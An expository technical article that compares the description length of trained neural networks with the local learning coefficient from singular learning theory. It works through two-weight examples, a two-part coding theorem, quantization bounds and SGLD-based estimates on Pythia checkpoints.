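# Measured description length of trained neural networks and estimates of the local learning coefficient

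## What is being compared when a network's description length is set against its local learning coefficient?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is low when the network's predictions on a body of data are good. Two networks can reach the same loss even if one memorises its examples using most of its weights and the other finds a general rule that needs only a few. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that the loss alone cannot measure how complex a trained network is.

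Description length and the local learning coefficient (LLC) are both measures of a network's complexity. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit something (a network, its training data, or both) under a stated code. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Roughly, it measures how fast the volume of weights that perform nearly as well around a trained network shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. Because the LLC is an exponent with no unit, rather than a number of bits, the claim that the two are related has to be made more precise before anyone can test it.

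### Loss as a code length

Suppose that a sender wants to pass a sequence of outcomes to a receiver, and that both hold the same probability model. An outcome to which the model assigns probability p then costs −log2 p bits. A fair coin flip costs one bit, and a word with probability 1/8 costs three. The reason is Kraft's inequality. If no codeword is the beginning of another, so that the receiver can tell where each one stops, then the codeword lengths ℓ(x) satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1. The numbers 2^(−ℓ(x)) therefore behave like probabilities. In the other direction, any probability distribution yields a code with lengths −log2 p, to within one bit, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*

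Language models are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens (words or pieces of words) that actually came next, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Software normally reports this loss in nats, which use natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts nats to bits. A model with a loss of 2.08 nats per token on a text of a million tokens can encode that text in about three million bits.

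That figure leaves out the model, which the receiver needs in order to decode anything. A two-part code pays for both. The sender first transmits the weights w, at a cost of C(w) bits, and then the data encoded with those weights, for a total of

C(w) + Σ −log2 p_w(x_i).

The minimum description length (MDL) principle prefers the model with the smallest total number of bits for describing the model and the data given the model. At 16 bits per weight, a network with a billion weights takes 16 billion bits to send before any tokens are sent, so the total depends heavily on how compactly the sender can describe the weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) showed by experiment that deep networks can compress their training data even when the bits for the parameters are counted.

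Hinton and van Camp applied this accounting to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). Their sender sees the inputs and the correct outputs, while their receiver sees only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights and then, for each training case, the gap between the network's output and the correct one. Earlier schemes had sent every weight to the same fine precision. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits", because a network takes far fewer bits to describe if some of its weights can be imprecise without making the predictions worse. Precision matters more here than size, since even small weights can carry a lot of information in their trailing digits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) raises this point against the standard practice of penalising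 large weights.

Rounding the weights makes the description of the network lossy, because the receiver gets slightly different weights from the sender's. The description of the data is still lossless. The receiver recovers every outcome exactly, but needs a longer second message wherever the rounded model predicts worse. If rounding raises the average loss by ε nats, then n data points take an extra nε/ln 2 bits to encode, and rounding shortens the total description only if it saves more than that on the weights. In compression experiments, researchers usually skip this comparison. They fix the loss increase they will accept, called the loss tolerance ε, and measure how small the network can get within it.

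Researchers measure a network's description length in three main ways. They can compress the weights, for instance by rounding them, until the loss has risen by ε, and record how much the weights were compressed. They can use a bits-back code, in which the sender draws random weights from a distribution around the trained ones, transmits the draw, and subtracts the random bits that the receiver can recover afterwards. (Hinton and van Camp made the argument for networks, though Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to Wallace in 1990.) Or they can use a prequential (online) code, which never transmits weights. The sender encodes each new block of data with a model trained only on the data already sent, and the receiver repeats the training as the blocks arrive.

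These procedures measure different things. Compressing a network to a tolerance gives a length for the network alone. A bits-back code gives a length for a distribution over weights, and a prequential code gives a single length for the data, which includes the model's description length without separating it out. A relation between the LLC and one of these lengths need not hold for the others.

### From precision to volume

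In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), a conference paper that preceded their better-known *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew a box around the trained weights, with one edge per weight, inside which the error stays tolerable. The wider the box is along one weight, the less precisely the sender has to state that weight. The number of bits needed for all the weights together is minus the logarithm of the box's volume, up to a constant, so halving the box's width along one weight adds one bit. Weights in a flat minimum, a large connected region of nearly constant error, therefore take fewer bits to describe than weights in a sharp one.

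A box is a crude stand-in for the full set of good weights, and the LLC concerns the full set. Write w* for the trained weights and L(w) for the loss at weights w. The excess loss is K(w) = L(w) − L(w*). Take a ball B around w* that is small enough for K never to go negative inside it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in B with K(w) ≤ ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, count the bits needed to pick out this set within the ball as

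−log2( V(ε) / Vol(B) ).

If the good weights fill one sixteenth of the ball, that makes four bits.

As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and for losses that are analytic functions of the weights (those that a power series describes near every point) it does so in a regular way:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, the whole number m ≥ 1 is its multiplicity, and c is a positive constant. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out, and Lau and colleagues interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small tolerance.

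In a regular model, one setting of the weights is best and the loss curves upward from it in every direction. The region K(w) ≤ ε is then close to an ellipsoid whose d axes each have a length proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. Neural networks are singular because they have directions in weight space along which the function does not change, or changes too slowly for a parabola to fit. These directions increase the volume near w*, so λ falls below d/2. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved the corresponding result for a whole model. In that result, λ and m govern the free energy, whose leading complexity term for n training samples is λ log n. Again, 2λ equals d in regular models and is smaller in networks.

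The coefficient was connected to coding from the start, because the free energy is also called the Bayesian code length, as Watanabe notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research* (2024). Urdshals and colleagues have since proved a similar theorem for two-part codes. Watanabe's original coefficient describes the best weights in the entire parameter space, so it doesn't distinguish between trained networks with the same architecture. Lau and colleagues made the coefficient local by restricting the volume to a ball around particular weights, w*. Their definition assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss on the true data distribution. Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large language model, and the values in experiments are estimates from a sampling procedure.

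### Two networks with the same coefficient

Small examples show how different λ is from a number of bits. They use two weights, each between 0 and 1, so the reference region is the unit square, with area 1. The tolerance is ε = 2^−8 = 1/256.

In the first case, K = w1², so the second weight has no effect, like a weight in a disconnected part of the network. The condition w1² ≤ 1/256 means w1 ≤ 1/16, so the good weights form a strip of area 1/16, which takes 4 bits to locate.

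The function K = w1²w2² is the excess loss of a minimal two-layer network, with output w2·w1·x, trained to output zero for every input under squared error (with inputs whose average square is 1). The excess loss is zero when either weight is zero. It is now within the tolerance when w1w2 ≤ 1/16. For w1 below 1/16, every w2 satisfies this condition, which contributes an area of 1/16. For larger w1, w2 can be at most 1/(16w1), and integrating from 1/16 to 1 contributes (1/16) ln 16. In general the area is √ε (1 + ln(1/√ε)), which is about 0.236 at this tolerance, or 2.1 bits.

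Both examples have λ = 1/2. When K is a product of even powers w_j^(2k_j), as it is here, λ is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2k_j), and m is the number of weights that attain it. For other functions, a theorem of Hironaka's gives a change of coordinates that puts K in this form, and the calculation then needs a correction for how the change distorts volume. The strip has m = 1, while the product has m = 2 because both weights attain the minimum. The resulting logarithm in the volume law nearly halves the description length.

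The table adds three functions on the same square. The last column gives the number of additional bits needed to go from ε = 2^−8 to ε = 2^−9.

| Excess loss K | λ | m | Area at ε = 2^−8 | Bits | Extra bits to halve ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 1 | 0.003 | 8.3 | 1 |
| w1² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.5 |
| w1²w2² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.236 | 2.1 | 0.37 |
| 16 w1² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.016 | 6 | 0.5 |
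| 65,536 w1⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.016 | 6 | 0.25 |

For each function with m = 1, the number of bits plotted against log2(1/ε) forms a straight line. The LLC is the slope of that line, and a description length is its height at one point. The constant c sets the intercept, so 16w1² needs two more bits than w1² at every sufficiently small tolerance, even though λ is the same. The two functions differ only in the units of w1. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss leaves λ and m unchanged, and they point out that the volume V(ε) itself can change.

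The function in the bottom row has half the coefficient of w1², yet at ε = 2^−8 it needs 6 bits against 4. Both functions need 8 bits at ε = 2^−16, and only at smaller ε does the function with the smaller coefficient have the shorter description. The effect of multiplicity fades even more slowly. At ε = 2^−20 the strip needs 10 bits and the product about 7, so the gap has grown from 1.9 bits to 3, although it has shrunk as a share of the total. Actual experiments use much larger tolerances. In their main results, Urdshals and colleagues allow the loss to rise by 0.5.

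The product also shows that a code may not use all the available volume. Suppose the sender must state each weight to its own fixed precision, as in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes. Any rectangle with sides parallel to the axes that fits under the curve w1w2 = 1/16 has an area of at most 1/16, so this sender needs 4 bits, the same as for the strip. Only a code that can use the region's long curved arms can reduce this to 2.1 bits. Rounding every weight of a real network to a common grid is a box code.

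### The hypothesis

The comparison tests the claim that a lower LLC (λ) around the trained weights means a larger volume of weights with loss within a given small tolerance, and therefore a shorter description. If so, a network with a lower LLC should be compressible further before its loss rises by ε.

The first step of this chain holds in the limit ε → 0. At the tolerances used in practice, it requires the networks being compared to have similar constants and multiplicities, or at least ones that don't counteract differences in λ. Whether this is true of networks with millions of weights has to be tested and can't be settled from the unit square example. The second step requires a code whose length varies with the volume. In a regular model, λ = d/2 at every minimum, so any difference in description length comes from the constant, that is, from curvature, and the hypothesis would be empty.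 It is meaningful for neural networks because their coefficients can differ from one set of trained weights to the next.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume itself, rather than the exponent, from a small number of samples. The volume seems to be the more direct quantity for predicting a description length at a fixed tolerance, but unlike the LLC, it depends on the choice of coordinates.

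Description length and the local learning coefficient are both relative to the architecture, which the sender and receiver share in advance and which isn't counted. Lau and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f1(x) + (1 − w⁸)f2(x), where f1 is something simple, such as the identity function, and f2 is a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the model computes f1, and the coefficient is 1/2. Near w = 0 it computes the lookup table, and the coefficient is 1/16, because small errors in w barely change the output when w is small and raised to the eighth power. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler solution. Lau and colleagues concede that the example feels contrived and suspect that real networks behave better, but it is a good reason to compare coefficients within one architecture first. Urdshals and colleagues do this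 with Pythia, a family of open language models, by comparing checkpoints of each model, which are copies of its weights saved during training.

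## What does theory predict about the link?

By the volume law, λ sets how fast the number of bits grows as the loss tolerance shrinks, but not the number of bits at any one tolerance. To connect λ to an actual code, Urdshals and colleagues first prove a theorem about the total length of a two-part code when the dataset is large. They then argue, less formally, that λ also applies to quantization (rounding the weights to a grid), the compression method in their main experiments. The theorem holds under its assumptions, but the quantization argument fails even for a loss function with two weights. The reason it fails helps distinguish compression schemes that should follow λ from those that need not.

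### The theorem

Let q be the true distribution of the data. A sender who knew q could do no better on average than to build the code on q itself. The redundancy R_n is the number of bits that a real code spends beyond this ideal on n data points. According to the theorem, some two-part code achieves

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

for every q that the model can represent exactly, when the data points are independent draws from q. Here λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity of q, and O(1) is a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. If the smaller terms are left aside, each doubling of the dataset adds λ bits.

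In a regular model with d weights, λ = d/2, so the λ log n term in the description length grows by half a bit per weight each time the number of samples n doubles. A rectangular grid over the weights, with spacing of order 1/√n, is enough to achieve this. Singular models have λ below d/2, and the proof for them needs a less obvious code.

The first step is to make the model finite. A network with continuous weights can represent a continuum of distributions, too many for each to have its own finite message. The sender and receiver therefore agree in advance on a net, a finite list of distributions such that every distribution in the model is within ε of one on the list. Distance here is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra code length per data point when the sender encodes data from one distribution with a code built for another.

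The next step gives each distribution on the list a codeword. As Yang and colleagues point out, Kraft's inequality turns a single distribution into a code, but a family of distributions doesn't determine a code until someone decides how to weight its members. Urdshals and colleagues weight them by volume. If V(p) is the volume of weights whose distributions lie within ε of p, and Vol(W) is the volume of the whole weight space, the codeword for p has length

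log( Vol(W) / V(p) ).

This codeword serves as the distribution's name, and it is short whenever the distribution takes up a large share of weight space, however many weights the network has. (Neighbouring regions overlap, so the shares of volume can add up to more than Kraft's inequality allows. Urdshals and colleagues note that a careful choice of the net keeps the discrepancy small.)

The sender now fits the model to the data by maximum likelihood, finds the closest distribution in the net, and transmits its name followed by the data encoded with it. The net's spacing should be ε = a/n for some constant a. The fitted distribution already differs from q by a divergence of order 1/n, because n data points cannot determine q more precisely, and this adds a bounded number of bits over the whole dataset. A net much finer than 1/n would lengthen the name without shortening the encoded data.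 A net coarser by a large factor g would lengthen the encoded data by something of order g while shortening the name by only about λ log g.

With that spacing, substituting a/n for ε in the volume law makes −log V(ε) equal to λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. However, λ describes the volume around q, while the sender needs the volume around the chosen net point, which depends on the data. Urdshals and colleagues show that the region around the net point contains one region around q and lies inside another. The tolerances of the two regions around q differ only by a constant factor, so the logarithms of their volumes differ only by a constant.

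In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), Watanabe derives the same two terms for the free energy, which is the length of a Bayesian code that averages the predictions of all weight settings. A code that specifies a single distribution is therefore longer than this one by at most a bounded number of bits.

### What the theorem assumes

The true distribution must lie in the model, the data points must be independent, and the set of possible outcomes must be finite. Every distribution in the model must give every outcome at least some fixed minimum probability. The weights must lie in a bounded region, the loss must be analytic in them, and n must be large. Urdshals and colleagues say they assume a finite outcome space only to simplify the exposition. They call the independence assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for language, since each token depends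 on the ones before it.

To get around this, the paper treats each chunk of text that fills the model's context window as one data point. For Pythia, a chunk is 2,048 tokens long, so the outcomes are all possible sequences of 2,048 tokens. This set is finite, but the proof relates the region around the net point to the regions around q by a constant factor at least as large as the number of possible outcomes. Even with a vocabulary of two tokens, that number would be 2^2048, which leaves the remainder uncertain by about 2,048 bits for each unit of λ. The main term, λ log2 n, contributes only about 30 bits per unit of λ for a billion chunks. The true remainder may be far smaller than the proof allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that λ log n is the larger part of the redundancy for a language model trained on any existing dataset.

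Realizability, the assumption that q lies in the model, also matters when applying the theorem to local estimates. The theorem uses the coefficient of the whole weight space, while experimenters estimate the local one at w*. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that restricting the weight space to a ball around w* makes the two agree. But the theorem applies inside that ball only if some point in it reproduces q exactly, and no language model reproduces the true distribution of text. Watanabe warns that when q lies outside a singular model, the free energy can behave differently from the formula.

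A bound that Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives needs neither independent data nor large n. It concerns a Bayesian predictor that starts with a uniform distribution over a box of weights and predicts N yes-or-no labels one after another. For any reference weights w* and any ε, its expected total cost in bits is at most

−log2( V_ε / V_box ) + Nε + (the expected cost of the same labels under w*),

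where V_ε is the volume of weights whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε bits. The bound contains the volume itself at a tolerance of one's choosing, so it has no unknown remainder. In exchange, the match must hold on every possible input, while the excess loss K averages over inputs. Bushnaq leaves open whether this stricter volume shrinks at the rate λ as ε goes to zero.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that there exists a code with redundancy λ log n to leading order. Nobody could run that code on a real network, because the sender and receiver would have to list every member of the net and measure the volume around each one. The theorem also doesn't show that any familiar compression scheme does as well.

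### A lower coefficient does not always mean a shorter total

The total length of a two-part code includes the data. For a solution with average loss L and coefficient λ, the leading terms are nL + λ log n. Suppose one solution has a loss of 1.000 nats per data point and λ = 10, while another has a loss of 0.999 nats and λ = 50. Their total lengths in nats are as follows.

| Data points n | Loss 1.000, λ = 10 | Loss 0.999, λ = 50 |
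|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,115 | 100,476 |
| 527,000 | 527,132 | 527,132 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,138 | 999,691 |

The solution with λ = 50 takes 40 log n more nats to describe than the one with λ = 10, but it saves 0.001 nats on every data point. Above roughly 527,000 data points, the savings exceed the extra description length, so it gives the shorter total despite having five times the coefficient. This calculation goes slightly beyond the theorem, which covers only solutions that match q exactly, because two solutions with different losses can't both match q.

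Urdshals and colleagues describe such reversals as phase transitions and note that mature theory explains them only for Bayesian learning. Researchers have also seen the estimated LLC rise as the loss falls in networks trained by gradient descent, but no theorem explains this. In both settings, a rising LLC during training does not mean that the network compresses its data less well. The prediction to test concerns only the weights, at a fixed increase in loss above the level the network has reached.

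### From volume to bits per weight

To get from volume to quantization, Urdshals and colleagues picture a grid over weight space that divides it into cells of width h. Rounding moves the trained weights w* to some other point in their cell. If the entire cell lies inside the region where K(w) ≤ ε, rounding cannot raise the loss by more than ε. Checking this for a network with millions of weights is hopeless, so they substitute a condition on volume: the cell, whose volume is about h^d, should have no more volume than the region. Setting the two volumes equal, and taking the number of grid intervals per weight to be proportional to 1/h, they arrive at

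b* = (λ/d) log2(1/ε)

bits per weight, up to a term of order (log log(1/ε))/d. The whole network then takes d·b* = λ log2(1/ε) bits.

A cell that fits inside the region cannot have more volume than the region, but a cell with less volume may still extend outside it. The formula therefore gives only a lower bound on the number of bits needed to guarantee safe rounding, and the actual number may be much higher.

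The formula also leaves out the constant c of the volume law, which is a serious omission at realistic network sizes. The LLC estimates that Urdshals and colleagues report for Pythia are in the hundreds. With λ = 300, a billion weights and their tolerance of ε = 0.5, the formula gives 300 bits for the entire network, or 0.0000003 bits per weight. Any grid with at least two values uses at least one bit per weight. Restoring c would raise b*, but a difference of 100 in λ between two checkpoints would still change it by only a ten-millionth of a bit. If experiments find a visible change in the critical quantization level n_q*, then either the true coefficients are vastly larger than the estimates, the constant changes along with λ, or the change has some other cause.

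Since b* is log2 n_q*, the formula makes log2 n_q* linear in λ, and therefore n_q* exponential in λ. Urdshals and colleagues plot n_q* against the estimated LLC and describe the straight lines they find as expected from the formula. An exponential looks straight over a narrow enough range, so their plots are compatible with the formula, but a straight line is weak evidence for this formula in particular.

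### A test with two weights

For K = w1² on the unit square with ε = 2^−8, d = 2 and λ = 1/2, so the formula gives b* = (1/4) × 8 = 2 bits per weight, or 4 bits in total. The weights with K ≤ ε form a strip of area 1/16, which takes log2(16) = 4 bits to locate, so the formula is correct as a measure of volume in this example.

Suppose the sender uses a uniform grid with 2 bits per weight. Each cell is a square with sides of 1/4, so its area is 1/16, the same as the strip's. But the strip is 1/16 wide and 1 long, so the cell doesn't fit inside it. A cell that starts at w1 = 0 extends to w1 = 1/4, where the excess loss is 1/16, sixteen times the tolerance. To fit, the cell must have sides of 1/16, which takes 4 bits for w1. Because the grid is uniform, the sender must also use 4 bits for w2, even though w2 has no effect on the loss, and the total is about 8 bits. A sender who knows that w2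 has no effect can set it to any agreed value and use only the 4 bits for w1, which matches the formula's figure.

The exact counts depend on how strict the sender is. Rounding errors spread evenly over an interval of width h have an average square of h²/12. If the sender only requires the average excess loss to stay within the tolerance, h can be as large as √(12/256) ≈ 0.22, and the totals fall to 4.4 bits for the uniform grid and 2.2 bits for the sender who skips w2. The uniform grid still needs twice as many bits, and halving ε still adds one bit to its total but only λ = 1/2 of a bit to the total for the sender who skips w2.

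The same calculation for a larger network gives a different link between λ and quantization. Let K be the sum of the squares of s weights, and let the other d − s weights be idle, so that λ = s/2. Rounding every weight with spacing h raises the loss by s·h²/12 on average. Keeping this at ε requires

h = √(12ε/s), or ½ log2( λ/(6ε) ) bits for each of the d weights.

With a uniform grid, n_q* does depend on λ here, but it grows with the square root of λ, whereas the formula makes it exponential in λ. Multiplying K by four doubles n_q* and leaves λ unchanged, so n_q* depends on how steeply the loss curves as well as on how many weights matter. In some networks, n_q* should therefore tend to rise with λ even if the volume argument plays no part in the trend.

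The two accounts differ in how n_q* depends on the tolerance ε. In this example, halving ε multiplies n_q* by √2 at every value of λ. The formula instead gives a factor of 2^(λ/d), which for a large language model is very close to 1 if the LLC estimates are even roughly correct.

### Codes that could reach the bound

Skipping w2 is an extreme case of giving different weights different precision. In *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026) calculate how much this can save in a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. They measure the squared error that rounding causes in the layer's output. When the inputs are uncorrelated, a rounding error of a given size in one weight contributes to that error in proportion to v, the average squared size of the input that weight multiplies.

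With a uniform grid, the output error is proportional to the arithmetic mean of the v's. With the best choice of spacings, each proportional to 1/√v, it is proportional to their geometric mean. The uniform grid therefore needs an extra

½ log2( arithmetic mean / geometric mean )

bits per weight to achieve the same error. For two inputs with v = 256 and v = 1, the means are 128.5 and 16, and the extra cost is 1.5 bits per weight. If an input is so weak that dropping its weight altogether does less damage than the error the sender has settled for, the best number of bits for that weight is zero.

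The arithmetic mean of the v's corresponds to curvature, and the geometric mean to volume. The region where v1w1² + … + vdwd² ≤ ε is an ellipsoid whose volume depends on the product of the v's, and so on their geometric mean. If the grid spacings are well chosen, the code length depends on this volume. Under a uniform grid, it depends instead on the sum of the v's, which one very sensitive weight can dominate.

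The sender can sometimes avoid unequal precision by choosing the weights' grid values together. For example, suppose K = (w1 + w2/4 − t)², where t is a learned number between 0 and 15/16, and both weights use the grid 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4. Each weight then takes 2 bits, as the formula prescribes for λ = 1/2 and ε = 2^−8. If the sender rounds each weight to its nearest grid value, the sum w1 + w2/4 can shift by as much as 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32, and the excess loss can reach six times the tolerance. But the 16 possible pairs of grid values give 16 different sums, spaced 1/16 apart, and one of them is always within 1/32 of t. Choosing the pair with that sum keeps the excess loss below 1/1000, well within the tolerance, and still takes only 4 bits.

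Ordentlich and Polyanskiy reach a similar conclusion for the linear layer. They cite a proof that a random list of codewords, generated without knowledge of the inputs, comes within 0.11 bits per weight of the theoretical optimum if the sender always picks the best codeword. Most of the loss in a naive scheme therefore comes from poor rounding rather than a poor grid. But finding the best grid point is computationally hard, so practical algorithms approximate it. GPTQ, a popular algorithm, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far.

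*WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) proves that GPTQ, which gives every column of the weight matrix the same precision, can fall arbitrarily far short of the optimum. The paper's algorithm, also called WaterSIC, varies the precision between columns and then compresses the resulting integers. It stays within 0.255 bits per weight of the optimum for all input statistics, assuming normally distributed weights and fine rounding. On real inputs the advantage may be small. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy calculate, using the inputs to the layers of the open language model Llama-3-8B, that GPTQ comes within about 0.1 bits per weight of WaterSIC if the sender first applies a random rotation, though the figure depends on the type of layer.

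This analysis concerns the output error of one layer, which is quadratic in the weights, so the low-loss region is an ellipsoid or a flat-sided extension of one. The analysis doesn't cover shapes such as the curved arms of w1²w2². A gap of 0.255 bits per weight is excellent by engineering standards, but it adds up to 255 million bits in a network with a billion weights. Differences of a few hundred in λ would be negligible by comparison.

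The length of one kind of code does depend only on the region's volume, whatever its shape. The sender and receiver run the same random number generator to produce the same long list of random weight settings, and the sender transmits the list position of a setting that works. If the good weights fill one sixteenth of the space, a good setting turns up after about 16 draws, and its position takes about 4 bits to state. For w1²w2², the curved arms count in full toward the volume, which shortens the code. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) builds a compression algorithm on this principle. Its code length is close to the KL divergence between the sender's target distribution over weights and the distribution the generator draws from. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* gives the relevant special case, in which the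 first distribution is uniform over the low-loss region and the second is uniform over the weight space. The divergence is then exactly minus the logarithm of the region's share of the volume.

The list is hard to search because its length doubles with every bit. The same paper estimates that the chance of a random initialization behaving almost exactly like the trained Pythia model with 31 million weights is about one in 10^360,000,000. Havasi and colleagues avoid such a search by splitting the weights into small blocks. A block with a budget of 16 bits needs only 65,536 draws, and after fixing each block they retrain the remaining weights. They also replace the low-loss region with a product of normal distributions, one per weight. This is manageable, but it no longer guarantees that the code length matches the region's volume.

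In their main experiments, Urdshals and colleagues round each weight separately to the nearest value on one uniform grid, without any of these refinements. Under this scheme, n_q* can follow λ only if the shape of the low-loss region, and with it the number of bits the grid wastes, stays about the same across checkpoints or changes in step with λ, and the theory gives no reason to expect either.

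## How is the coefficient estimated, and what does the estimate respond to?

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with a billion dimensions, but the volume law also determines an average that experimenters can estimate by sampling. They draw weights near w* with probability proportional to e^(−nβK(w)), where K(w) is the excess loss, n is the number of data points, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly a higher loss lowers the probability of a weight setting. If m = 1, the volume of weights whose excess loss is close to K is proportional to K^(λ−1). Multiplying this by e^(−nβK) gives a gamma distribution for the excess loss with mean λ/(nβ), so the average excess loss times nβ is λ.

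Lau and colleagues built their estimator on this relation:

λ̂ = nβ ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) ).

The average E runs over weights drawn from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² ).

With β = 1, the first term gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. A smaller β tempers the posterior, so the loss constrains the weights less. The second term pulls the samples back towards w*; without it, they could move away to other solutions. A larger localization strength γ makes this pull stronger.

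Watanabe proved in 2013 that an estimator of this kind is unbiased in the limit of large n if β is proportional to 1/log n. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out that the proof assumes a bounded region around w*, which the pull only approximates. For Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues rejected β = 1/log n as too small for stable estimation. They set nβ = 30 and γ = 300.

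### Drawing the samples

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. It works as follows.

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a small batch of data and compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights.
3. Change the weights by −(η/2)( nβ g + γ(w − w*) ) + √η ξ, where η is the step size and ξ is fresh standard normal noise, one number per weight.
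4. Record the loss on the batch and return to step 2.
5. At the end, average the recorded losses (usually without the early ones), subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

If the steps are small and the run is long, the noise and the two restoring forces should balance, so the visited weights follow the intended distribution.

Plain SGLD uses the same step size for every weight. A step small enough for the steepest directions barely moves the weights in the flat ones. Urdshals and colleagues use a preconditioned variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, as the standard training algorithm RMSProp does. The variant keeps a running average v_i of the squared gradient for each weight i. In both the gradient term and the noise, it replaces the step size η with η/(√v_i + a), where a is a small constant, so weights with small gradients take longer steps.

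The estimate for each Pythia checkpoint used four chains with batches of 32 text chunks. The chains had 200 steps for models with fewer than a billion weights and 100 steps for larger ones. The step size fell from 10^−3 for the model with 14 million weights to 3 × 10^−6 for the model with 6.9 billion. A single estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 graphics processor.

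### The estimate when the loss is quadratic

The estimator has a simple closed form under a quadratic approximation. Suppose that the excess loss near w* is ½ Σ h_i u_i², where u_i is the displacement along the i-th principal direction and h_i ≥ 0 is the curvature there. The sampling distribution is then normal, and the variance of u_i is 1/(nβh_i + γ). Averaging the excess loss and multiplying by nβ gives

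λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ).

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the same formula and identifies it as half of what the physicist David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters. Each direction contributes at most 1/2, which is the amount it contributes to the true coefficient in a quadratic model. How close the contribution is to 1/2 depends on the size of h_i relative to γ/(nβ). In the Pythia settings, γ/(nβ) is 10.

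| Curvature h | Contribution to λ̂ at nβ = 30, γ = 300 | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.495 | 0.5 |

A direction of curvature 10 contributes half its full value. If every curvature is far below 10, the denominator is close to γ, and λ̂ is approximately the Hessian trace (the sum of the curvatures) divided by 20. λ̂ then measures how steep the loss is, rather than counting the directions in which the loss rises at all, as λ does.

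Very different networks can therefore give the same estimate. An estimate of 300 could come from about 600 directions with curvatures far above 10, where λ is also about 300, or from a billion directions with a curvature of 0.000006 each, where λ is 500 million.

### What changes at a singular point

The formula fails where the curvature is zero but the loss still rises. For K = w1²w2², both curvatures at the origin are zero, so the formula gives 0, although λ = 1/2. The estimator gets closer, by an amount that depends on the settings. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that with nβ = 10,000, γ = 1/4 and a starting point slightly off the origin, a perfect sampler would return 0.43. The gap from 1/2 shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log(nβ).

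With the Pythia settings, a perfect sampler started at the origin would return about 0.0003 for the same function. The pull towards w* alone limits each weight's standard deviation to 1/√300 ≈ 0.058. The product w1²w2² then averages 1/300², which is so small that the loss has almost no influence on where the samples go. The estimate is thirty times that average, or 1/3000. For K = w1⁴, which has λ = 1/4, the same reasoning gives about 0.001.

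A real network's loss may be less flat than these two functions are near the origin. Multiplying w1²w2² by a million leaves λ at 1/2 but raises the estimate at the Pythia settings from 0.0003 to about 0.37. So λ̂, unlike λ, depends on the scale of the loss at singular points too.

### How far the Pythia samples travel

Urdshals and colleagues measure L in nats per token, so with nβ = 30 their λ̂ is thirty times the average rise in loss among the sampled networks. They report estimates in the hundreds. An estimate of 300 means the sampled networks' average loss is 10 nats per token higher than the trained network's. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of only 10.8 nats per token, so the sampled networks have lost nearly all their ability to predict text. An average rise of 0.5 nats per token, the tolerance in the compression experiments, would give an estimate of 15.

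The same arithmetic helps explain why the estimates are so low for models with up to billions of weights, a problem that Urdshals and colleagues list among the serious ones in current practice. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 500 million, half the number of weights in a billion-weight model, would require the loss to rise by an average of about 17 million nats per token. The estimator therefore cannot return anything close to half the number of weights for a model of this size, whatever the true coefficient is.

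Direct measurements also suggest that the samples travel far. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD under standard settings moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions. When they strengthened the pull toward the trained weights enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull and not the loss.

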